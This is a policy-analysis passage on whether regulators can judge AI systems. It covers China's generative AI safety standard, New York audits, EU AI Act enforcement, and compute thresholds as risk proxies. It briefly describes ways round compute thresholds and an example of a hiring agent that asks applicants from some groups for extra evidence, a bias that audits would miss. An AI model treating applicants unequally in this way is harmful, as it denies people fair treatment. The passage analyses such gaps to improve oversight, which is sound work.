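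The company's assessment follows a national method. The *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document of February 2024, required providers to carry out the assessment and submit the report when they filed. A formal national standard of the same name (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) builds on that text and took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks, of which eight concern political and otherwise illegal content, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

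The provider has to build banks of test questions and update them at least once a month. Testers then draw questions at random.

| What testers check | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
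| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The provider also may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it contains illegal or unhealthy content. After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images, and at least 96% of them must be clean.

This method has one clear advantage over New York's, which is that it measures both kinds of error. A model fails if it gives too many bad answers or refuses too many questions that it should answer. Some of those questions are about China's political system, history and beliefs, so a provider can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject.

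But the 90% pass mark has the same weakness as New York's pooled ratios. The 14 risks outside politics and discrimination need only 20 questions each, and one of them is endangering someone's physical or mental health. A random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would contain about ten of those 20 questions. A model could answer all ten dangerously and lose only one percentage point. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this, though the provider would need more questions per risk to get a reliable result.

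The provider does most of the technical judging, since it writes the questions and can run the tests itself. The standard also encourages providers to train the model on a bank of risky questions and then test it again. If a provider uses the same questions for its filing, the score will mostly measure how well the model learned them. A provincial office that wanted an independent result would need its own questions and people who could judge the answers.

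Provincial officials get a method for assessing systems. DCWP's reviewers also had one on paper but did not use it. For each requirement, the standard sets out what assessors should inspect, what they should expect to find and when the result counts as compliant. For example, they must look at at least 10% of the records on data sources, which somebody with no training in machine learning could do. Many organisations drafted the standard, including universities, government testing bodies, and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, so the expertise is mostly national and partly the industry's own. The standard's translators at Georgetown University think it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter measures, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release new models.

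The offices are also limited to what the method covers. All 31 risks concern the content of training data and answers. None is specifically about helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, although an answer that gave such help might count as endangering national security. A chatbot as good as Claude Mythos at finding software flaws could pass all three tests, because none of them measures that ability.

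### When public bodies judge the tools they use

Local bodies also buy and run AI systems, which puts them in the position of the employers in New York rather than the regulator. The office of the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, also audited the use of AI by New York State agencies and reported in April 2025. The state's Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) had issued an AI policy more than a year earlier, but it contained only two sentences on managing bias, and ITS had no inventory of the AI systems in use. DiNapoli said the policy left agencies free to decide what counted as responsible use, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025).

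The agencies had not filled the gap themselves. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight* (2025) reports that only the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had a policy requiring review, and that the DMV had no specific procedures for enforcing it. The DMV disagreed, saying it had procedures for testing the accuracy of a document-processing system. The state's Office for the Aging said it had not at first known about the AI policy and had thought it did not apply to the office's own use of AI. An agency that does not know its systems count as AI under the rules will not start an assessment.

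The auditors also described training as "non-existent", according to New York Focus, and predicted that the state's planned inventory would miss some uses of AI. The resulting inventory did have gaps. ITS updated its policy in March 2025 in response to the auditors' findings.

New York's State Comptroller made three recommendations in 2023 to OTI, New York City's technology office. His follow-up audit of 27 August 2026 found that OTI had partly carried out all three, according to Smart Cities Dive. OTI still had not defined acceptable uses of AI tools, set requirements for approving them, or written procedures for checking data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias. The city depends on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). OTI replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That may reflect better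 reporting or just more tools, and OTI can't tell which without independent checks.

OTI, which was supposed to give DCWP technical help with hiring tools, has a mixed record with AI itself. It built MyCity, an online portal for city services that includes an AI chatbot. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information, and that OTI had managed the project poorly. The city had spent more than $100 million on MyCity as a whole. OTI disagreed with all the audit's recommendations and made no changes, according to a summary from the New York City Comptroller (2025). DCWP should still have asked OTI for help, since OTI's staff probably know more about statistics than complaint handlers do. But a city should be well placed to find out that its own chatbot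 gives residents wrong answers about city services, and in this case a separate audit office had to press the point.

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017, scanning crowds and comparing faces with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged this, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force had acted unlawfully, in part by failing to check the system for bias. The force had written a data protection impact assessment, which sets out a system's privacy risks and how the organisation will deal with them. The judges found it deficient because it wrongly assumed that the system did not infringe people's right to privacy.

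The force had also never satisfied itself that the software was free of bias by race or sex. The manufacturer would not disclose the details needed to check this, for commercial reasons. The judges accepted that the refusal might be understandable, but held that the force could not delegate its legal duty to consider equality. They concluded that the police had no good way of knowing whether the software was biased, but did not find that it was.

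The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, later tested the facial recognition software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, and reported in 2023. The software has a match threshold, which sets how similar two faces must be before it alerts an officer. At a threshold of 0.6, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups. At lower settings, the software wrongly flagged black people more often than other groups. The result therefore holds only if officers keep the threshold high enough, and confirming that they do requires checking the settings on the day.

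### What a city can see

A local body is closest to how people use a system. It can find out what threshold a police facial recognition van is using, or whether a recruiter ever overrules the hiring software. Whether New York City's Local Law 144 covers an employer depends on what the recruiter does, which nobody could learn by testing the software alone. The city also runs the phone line that a rejected applicant would call, although New York's experience shows that a phone line is not enough.

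Some harms can't be detected by looking at a single city or employer. Bommasani and colleagues followed the same people through applications to different companies and found that the software rejected some of them everywhere they applied. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, more than independent decisions would produce. In 42 cases, different companies were using the same model, so a rejection by one meant a rejection by the other. The team estimated that an applicant would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. One employer's bias audit would not show this pattern. The researchers found it because the vendor gave them data on all 156 employers, which a city has no power to demand from a company outside its jurisdiction.

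Employers that build their hiring tools on the same few general-purpose models could create the same pattern, even if they buy from different vendors. These models would also make the city's definitions harder to apply. Local Law 144 covers simplified outputs, such as a score or a ranking, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot's paragraph on each candidate counts.

AI agents add a kind of bias that the impact ratio would miss. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that make decisions about people, includes one that checks whether an agent asks for extra evidence more often for candidates from some groups. Current bias audits do not check for this. Suppose an agent asks black applicants for an additional reference, some of them give up, and the agent passes the rest at the same rate as other applicants. If the auditor counts only completed applications, the ratio is 1 despite the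 dropouts.

DCWP could catch an agent doing this without access to the model, by sending in matched applications under different names and comparing the requests that come back. Researchers used a similar method between 2019 and 2021, sending 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies.

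## Can national authorities enforce the EU AI Act?

From December 2027, authorities across the European Union will have to judge hiring software too. They will have much stronger powers than New York City has, and many more kinds of AI to check. The EU's AI Act, which has been taking effect in stages since 2024, covers AI in areas including hiring, credit, policing, toys and medical devices. Each of the 27 member states has to appoint its own authorities to enforce it.

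### Who supervises what

The Act bans a few uses of AI and requires some other systems, such as chatbots, to tell people they are dealing with a machine. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its maker intends it for one of eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring. Providers, the companies that develop these systems and sell them under their own name, must test them, manage their risks and document how they work.

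National authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, while the European Commission alone enforces the separate rules on general-purpose models (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, European Parliament research service, 2026). Each member state needs a notifying authority, which approves the outside assessors that check some systems before sale. It also needs at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market and can fine their makers.

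In July 2026 the EU changed how it divides supervision of AI systems between the Commission and national authorities. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has sole charge of a system when the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying model. It also supervises AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems even when one company made both the system and the model, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. They also supervise products that other companies build on a developer's model, which are probably far more numerous.

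### Staff and powers

Article 70 of the Act requires states to give their authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources", according to the European Commission's *Article 70* page. Each authority must also have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and data computing, according to Springlex's copy of the Act, *Article 70 Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact*. Mondaq's *Ireland appoints its AI Act competent authorities* also lists expertise in data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights as a requirement. Every two years, states must report to the Commission on whether the money and staff are adequate.

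Article 70 sets no minimum headcount or budget. A government that hires three people can tell the Commission that three is adequate, and the Commission would have to show that it isn't. An authority could easily have lawyers but nobody who can design a test of an AI system.

The Act gives national authorities broad legal powers. Under Article 74 and older EU rules on product inspection, an authority can demand a provider's documentation and datasets, enter its premises without warning, obtain samples of the product, and have the product taken off the market.

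Under *Article 74*, an authority can ask for the source code of a high-risk system only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies and has already found that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents were not enough. The law firm CMS, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, doubts that most authorities could interpret the code and thinks asking for it would rarely be proportionate.

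The power to inspect source code is less useful for products built on general-purpose models. The vendor's code would show what instructions the product sends to the model and what it does with the answers, but the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training, which no inspector can read like a program. Inspectors would usually learn more by running the product on a few hundred cases, but this requires someone who can choose the cases well.

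### How many states have an authority?

States were supposed to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU*. In March 2026, Marcelin counted only eight of 27 states on the Commission's list of single points of contact, the authorities that deal with the public, the Commission and other states on their country's behalf.

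The eight states had chosen very different bodies. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists communications regulators for Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia, the data protection authority for Luxembourg, a consumer protection body for Latvia, the cybersecurity agency for Italy, a new AI supervision agency for Spain and a government minister for Ireland. The choices of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain still awaited final adoption.

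The list understates progress a little, because a state can pass a law before the Commission lists its contact point. Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* (2026), a survey of 19 countries by a regulatory research firm, found that Denmark, Finland and Italy had national AI laws in April and that nine more countries had proposed them. But in August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark, despite its law, had still not appointed a national supervisor, which left Danes without a route for complaints. Perhaps the Danish law covered only part of the Act.

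Enforcement of the transparency rules began that month anyway. States were "expected" to have appointed and funded their authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Some authorities are evidently at work, since member states met in Brussels on 18 November to compare experiences of market surveillance (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The number of appointed authorities has probably risen since the spring, but it would need to have more than tripled to cover every state.

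Nine of the countries in Cullen International's survey, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, had given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators. This may be because these regulators already employ engineers and are used to dealing with large technology companies. The European Data Protection Board had argued for its own members, the data protection authorities. gdpr.blog.hu's *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024) quotes its recommendation that they supervise the high-risk systems covered by Article 74(8), in areas such as law enforcement, migration and justice, and that states consider them for most other Annex III uses.

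CMS instead based its figure of about 2,000 authorities on the Commission's lists of the national bodies that inspect products under EU law, reasoning that whoever inspects a product should also inspect the AI inside it. The lists cover 38 product categories and include the Hellenic Recycling Agency and an economic inspectorate in Madeira. CMS separately counts 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights.

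The number of bodies that will actually judge AI is likely to be much smaller. The 38 categories include tobacco, crystal glass and textile labels, none of which is covered by the product laws in the Act's Annex I. Since the July amendments, the full high-risk rules apply directly to products under 11 such laws. A body that has inspected lifts for years can be on a list without having hired anyone for AI, although CMS also took the lists as a sign that states had met the August 2025 deadline.

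### Spain, Germany and Ireland

Under the draft Spanish law described by CMS, Spain's AI agency would enforce most of the bans, the transparency rules, and the high-risk rules for five of the eight areas in Annex III, including hiring. A company selling hiring software would deal mainly with an agency that works only on AI.

Germany's draft law makes the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms, energy and other networks, the main authority, but leaves many others in place. The Bundesnetzagentur describes a plan to extend the remit of the outside assessors already working in existing product sectors such as radio equipment. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that a German draft of September 2025 proposed 100 full-time posts for the national body. Other states were still settling the size of their authorities. Britain's Ofcom has roughly 60 AI specialists,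 but the German figure covers all staff, and the national bodies will also run a help desk and a scheme for testing new products under supervision.

Ireland divided enforcement of the Act among 15 existing regulators, each responsible for AI in its own field, with a central authority to coordinate them. *Ready, set, regulate* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that each regulator must have adequate staff, money and infrastructure of its own.

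A single agency with 100 staff could assign ten of them to test only hiring tools. If the same 100 were spread evenly over 15 regulators, each regulator would have fewer than seven people to cover law, complaints and inspections as well as testing. But each of those small teams could consult colleagues in the same office who had spent 20 years on the sector.

### Why the deadlines moved

The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The amending regulation, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delays are 16 and 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes.

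One official reason for the delay was that national authorities were set up late. Recital 40, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, cites "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities" alongside the late arrival of technical standards and guidance. Recital 2 makes a similar point about slow national preparations. The preamble presents the late setup as a burden on companies, which would have faced duties without standards to follow or officials to ask. It does not say that the authorities lacked expertise.

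The delay is therefore only indirect evidence about expertise. But it does mean that nobody has yet enforced the high-risk rules against a hiring tool, so any judgement of how well national authorities will do is a forecast.

The extra time helps only if governments use it to hire and practise. States must have a regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, where companies develop and test new systems under an authority's supervision. This guarantees authorities four months of practice before the Annex III rules apply. A system already on sale by the deadline comes under the rules only if its maker later changes its design significantly, though systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. Authorities will probably have to decide in their first year whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

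### Would similar systems get similar verdicts?

CMS expects some unpredictability in the first years because so many bodies will interpret the same text. The text also seems hard to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not firmly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI under the Act. The share would presumably be lower now, because the study dates from March 2023, before lawmakers had finished the Act, and the Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. Still, where experts are unsure, officials in Riga and Lisbon could well decide the same case differently.

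The Act has a procedure for such disagreements. When an authority acts against a system, it notifies the Commission and the other states. If one of them objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. This works better against an authority that is too strict than against one that is too lenient, because an authority that does nothing has taken no measure to object to. The European AI Board, where the states meet, can advise but not overrule. Marcelin contrasts this with data protection law, where national authorities must cooperate on cross-border cases.

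Critics also tend to overlook an advantage of having scattered authorities, which is that one competent authority may be enough to expose a faulty system sold in all 27 states. If each authority had an independent 5% chance of finding the fault in a given year, the chance that at least one would find it would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. In practice their chances would be less independent, because they would all read the same documents from the same provider. An authority that did its own testing would therefore add much more to the combined chance than one that checked the paperwork again.

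Defenders of the Act's design can also point out that EU product safety law has always worked through specialised bodies. According to Springlex's *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*, the authority that already inspects a product also inspects its AI, unless the state chooses another authority and ensures coordination. Where a product law already has a procedure equivalent to the Act's, inspectors use that one, according to *AI Act Documents*. This makes sense for lifts, because the inspector already knows what makes them dangerous. Despite its worries, CMS accepts that no single authority could do the job, since banking supervisors can't regulate banks without regulating the AI that banks use.

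But the argument is much weaker for the uses in Annex III. States had no existing inspectorate for recruitment software or exam-marking systems whose remit they could extend. A telecoms regulator that takes on hiring tools has to learn about both hiring and AI, so it starts without the sector knowledge that is supposed to justify the design. An equality body or labour inspectorate would know more about hiring but probably less about software.

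Both kinds of body will struggle to recruit. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical staff at the Commission's AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, against $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies. They give no figures for national authorities but say these face similar obstacles and compete with the Commission for the same people. The pay gap matters most for jobs that require knowledge of frontier models. An authority checking hiring tools also needs statisticians and inspectors, who cost much less. New York's State Comptroller found potential violations that the city's own agency had missed, without having to outbid AI companies for staff.

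### A recruitment agent, layer by layer

A software vendor might sell an agent that reads job applications, questions candidates by chat and gives the employer a ranked list. The agent would run on another company's general-purpose model. Choosing staff is a high-risk use, and national authorities supervise it, as Digital Magazin's *EU-AI-Office* notes. But several bodies would each see part of the agent.

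| Layer | Who could examine it | What that body might miss |
|---|---|---|
| The general-purpose model | The Commission, through the AI Office | How the agent treats applicants |
| The vendor's agent | National market surveillance authority | Why the model behaves as it does |
| The employer's use of it | National market surveillance authority | Faults that show up only across many employers |
| Discrimination and personal data | Equality body, data protection authority | Technical details the other bodies hold |
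| Outside tools the agent calls on | Nobody directly under the Act | Most of it |

Suppose the national authority submits matched applications, as New York City could, and finds that the agent asks applicants with foreign names for extra references. The cause could be the model's training, the vendor's instructions or a setting the employer chose. The authority can inspect the vendor and the employer, but under the Act, the Commission supervises the model.

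The authority has some ways to get information from across that boundary. Model suppliers must now agree in writing with vendors of high-risk systems on what information and technical access the vendors will get, and the July amendments added fines for breaching this duty. If the authority still can't finish its investigation, the Act lets it ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. The AI Office may have little to pass on. The EU's code of practice requires developers of the most powerful models to assess four specified risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that unfair treatment is not one of them, though developers must also look for other large-scale risks.

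The authority doesn't need to know the cause before it acts. It can order the vendor to fix the agent or stop selling it, just as a toy inspector can ban a toy without finding out which factory supplied the bad paint. But if the fault is in the model, every other vendor's agent that uses the model may share it. The national authority would have dealt with one product, and only the AI Office could deal with the model.

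If the model's developer also sells the recruitment agent, the AI Office would supervise both, because hiring is not among the exceptions that the amending regulation reserves for the states. A national authority that suspected a violation would have to send the AI Office a reasoned request with the facts and the rules it thinks the company broke. The AI Office could take up to four months to say whether it would act. The national authority would still supervise employers that use the agent. Two almost identical agents could therefore have different supervisors, depending on whether the seller also developed the model.

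An employer might also use a general-purpose assistant, rather than a specialist vendor's product, to rank its applicants. If this turns the assistant into a high-risk system, the employer takes on the provider's legal duties. The assistant's maker must then help by providing documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its product is not to be turned into a high-risk system. With that exemption, a small firm could have a provider's duties while knowing very little about the system, and the national authority would have to get its answers from that firm.

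Under the amended Article 77, the equality body can obtain documents that exist under the Act, but it has to ask the market surveillance authority for them. It keeps any powers it has under other laws to question the employer directly. A public employer would have to assess the agent's effects on fundamental rights before using it and send the results to the market surveillance authority. But if that authority has two people working on hiring, both the equality body's requests and these assessments will have to wait for the same two people.

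### Watching an agent after it goes on sale

Most of the information the Act gives authorities describes a system before it goes on sale. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this suits agents badly, because their behaviour depends on the tools, permissions and people around them. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. After a first attempt lost money, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. An inspector who had tested it only at Anthropic would have had little reason to expect those losses.

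The same could happen to a recruitment agent that works well for a bank in Frankfurt and badly for a farm in Andalusia. The Act requires providers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents, but a provider has to report only after it sees a causal link between the system and the harm. That link can be hard to see with an agent, because the model, the vendor's software and an outside tool may each have contributed. Rejected applicants seldom know that anything went wrong, so many hiring failures will never be treated as incidents. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that a provider of a high-risk system must investigate a serious incident but has no specific duty to report what it found.

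The Commission calls complaints from individuals "an essential contribution" to enforcement. Anyone in the EU can complain about a suspected violation without proving harm, but complaints can still be misdirected, as most of the test calls to New York's helpline were.

Gardhouse and colleagues want authorities to monitor agents' behaviour continuously instead of relying on periodic reports. They wrote their legal analysis before any authority had enforced the high-risk rules, and they may underestimate what existing powers allow. Article 74 lets authorities carry out inspections and obtain samples remotely. An inspector could probably use it to submit the same 50 pairs of matched applications to a hiring agent every month and compare the results. That would catch a change in the model even if the vendor had not noticed it, and would take a few days' work per product. Whether an authority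 does this will depend mostly on whether it has the staff.

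## Can compute thresholds and test scores replace expert judgement?

An authority without the staff to test a hiring agent every month will look for something easier to check, such as how much computing went into the model, how many people use the product, or how the vendor scored on a standard test. These are proxy indicators, which stand in for the risk. Officials relied on proxies long before AI. A traffic officer cannot measure how dangerous a particular driver is, but danger rises with speed, and a radar gun can measure speed in a second.

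### What makes a good proxy

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out what a regulator should want from a proxy for the risk of a general-purpose model. The proxy should rise and fall with the risk, cost little to measure, and be hard for a company to lower without also lowering the risk. Outsiders should be able to verify it without seeing trade secrets, preferably before the model goes on sale. It also helps if the proxy tracks a company's resources, so that small firms escape duties they can't afford.

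No indicator is good in every respect. A full risk estimate would be the most accurate indicator, but a body that could produce one wouldn't need a proxy. The proxies now in use have different strengths and weaknesses.

| Proxy | What it indicates | Cost of checking | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly how capable the model may be | Low | Stay just under the line, or improve the model by other means |
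| Number of users | How many people a failure could reach | Low, but only after launch | Count users narrowly |
| Category of use | How bad a failure could be in that setting | Low | Declare a different purpose |
| Test scores | How the model did on those questions, on that day | Moderate to high | Train on the questions, or publish only the good results |
| Certificates and paperwork | Whether somebody followed a procedure | Low | Write better paperwork |

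Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the large-scale risks it creates. Counting users works for a social network, where most of the people at risk are users. It works badly for an AI recruitment agent, which might have 300 recruiters as users and 300,000 applicants who never chose it. A regulator would have to ask how many people the system affects, and the vendor may not know.

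Category of use is the proxy that best suits sector regulators because it draws on knowledge they already have. The AI Act relies on it heavily, but the categories still need interpreting. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that since July, AI that only does jobs such as user assistance or performance optimisation does not count as a safety component of a product, whereas AI whose failure could endanger health does. Software that optimises the motor of an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein, sounds like performance optimisation, but it is a safety component if a fault could change the dose, and judging that requires someone who understands infusion pumps.

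Paperwork also needs a second look. Under the same amendments, a manufacturer that product law allows to assess its own product against agreed European standards does not need an outside assessor just because it adds high-risk AI. A declaration on file may therefore mean only that the manufacturer checked its own work. Even a regulator's clearance can rest mainly on a product's similarity to an earlier device, as most of the FDA's AI clearances do.

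### Counting the computing

Training compute has had the most attention from lawmakers, partly because anyone can estimate it. A model learns from text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. So:

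training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Leading models seem to train on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). Training a model with 400 billion parameters on that many tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The arithmetic is easy, but an official needs to know which parameters to count, because many models send each token through only part of the network. If this model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the answer would be 3.6 × 10²⁴, a tenth as much.

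Outsiders can also check the figure. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ would therefore keep 10,000 of them busy for about 19 weeks, and longer in practice because chips seldom run at full speed. The cloud company renting out the chips would know roughly how long they ran, without learning anything about the model's design or data. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, renting them would cost around $25 million, so this proxy also spares most small firms.

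### Which laws use which line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the July amendments did not change the timetable for these duties. The EU is therefore already using its compute threshold, while the main rules that depend on category of use do not apply until 2027 and 2028.

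In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. California used the same figure in its 2025 law on frontier models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the UK's approach as still emerging and not set in statute, with comparable but less prescriptive benchmarks. An early draft of a Chinese AI law listed training compute among the criteria for "critical AI".

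The 400-billion-parameter model, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, is above the EU's threshold and below California's. With the same 15 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. Neither threshold marks a point where models are known to become dangerous. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the risk from a given amount of compute is very uncertain, so a low threshold will catch many harmless models and a high one will miss some dangerous ones.

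### Getting more from the same compute

The argument for counting compute is that more compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is imperfect. Developers have also found ways to increase capability that add little to the count.

One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's output. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 5 trillion tokens and a 30-billion-parameter model trains on them. Training the small model takes 6 × 30 billion × 5 trillion, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The EU's count is higher because Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the computing used to generate synthetic data. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the text adds 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is about 4.9 × 10²⁴, roughly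 half the EU's threshold. The recital's list does not include the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the large model, although the small model may have gained much of its ability from it.

Reinforcement learning also adds capability after the main training run. The model attempts tasks, people or software score the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) usually takes about 1% as much compute as the main run. If a developer got a fivefold gain for 1% more compute, a model with a count of 8.1 × 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with 4 × 10²⁵.

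Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in the main training run, partly because other companies fine-tune the same model many times and measuring it each time would be impractical. That made sense in 2024, when the stages after the main run used little compute. But Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from those later stages. If those stages also use a growing share of the compute, the EU's wider count will miss less than a count of the main run alone, though it will be harder to do.

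Users can also get more out of a model by running it longer or more often, which doesn't change its training compute. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 20% of its attempts. Someone who runs it ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one success, and can easily tell which attempt worked. Ansari compared the EU, US and UK approaches and found that none imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that can make up the difference with repeated attempts or longer reasoning.

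Some developers could avoid notice altogether by spreading a training run over many small clusters. The total compute would be unchanged, but no single cloud company would see a run large enough to report. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored computing clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous.

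### The case for a first filter

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, concluded that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an earlier paper by Ansari, quotes her and adds that fine-tuning and the reuse of existing models can keep a capable model below the threshold. Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this, but they argue that a threshold can be useful for deciding which models to examine even if it is a bad way to decide what to do about them.

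Suppose 20 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a compute threshold picks out 100 models, including 18 of the dangerous ones. Experts who examined only those 100 would do a tenth of the work but miss two dangerous models. If a government instead banned every model above the threshold, it would block 82 harmless models and still miss the same two.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends using compute only as an initial filter, with capability tests as the key trigger for stronger safeguards. Heim and Koessler add that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and less final the requirement attached to it should be. A company that has to send a notification because of a crude measure loses little time. They compare compute thresholds with the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration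 and go into detail only if it does.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) makes a similar case. It examines four ways to get round a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using extra computing when the model runs. It still defends thresholds as an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models early. I find this persuasive for an authority that has experts to do the second stage, but an authority without them would have a list of 100 models and nobody to examine them.

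Experts are also needed to find models that the filter misses. The AI Act lets the Commission classify a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk, but somebody has to notice the model first. Caputo expects the compute line to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives the AI Office's scarce staff a definite cut-off. He also thinks the approach relies on a small group of leading companies that officials already know about. Officials might overlook a capable distilled model from an unfamiliar company.

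Officials also have to keep adjusting the threshold. They have reason to lower it as training becomes more efficient, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. They have reason to raise it as chips get cheaper, because the duties would otherwise reach smaller and smaller firms, or if evidence shows that models just above the threshold are harmless. Applying a threshold takes only arithmetic, but setting one well requires knowing what models on both sides of it can do.

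For most sector regulators and local bodies, compute is of little help with the decisions they face. A hospital choosing between two prescribing agents may find that both run on models far above the 10²⁵ threshold, and a model far below it can still recommend the wrong dose. Heim and Koessler say that rules on how people apply AI, including rules against discrimination, should usually depend on other criteria, such as the type of use. But the threshold can still be useful to a hospital. Developers have a legal duty to evaluate models above it that are on the EU market, so the hospital can ask the agent's vendor what those evaluations showed.

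### What 300 clean trials prove

Test scores measure risk more directly than compute does, because they come from the model's actual behaviour. Suppose the hospital gives the prescribing agent 300 past cases, and a pharmacist finds no dangerous drafts. As with the 3,000 test questions for a generative medical device, a clean result doesn't rule out failures. If the agent's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean drafts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. That could still mean up to about 1,000 dangerous drafts in 100,000.

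When a test has no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on the failure rate. One dangerous draft in 300 would raise that limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The 1% is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. Whether the hospital can accept this uncertainty depends on how much harm a failure would cause. Up to 1,000 failures in 100,000 letters would be a nuisance if they were misspelt street names, but could kill people if they were drafts prescribing penicillin to allergic patients, even though a doctor has to sign them.

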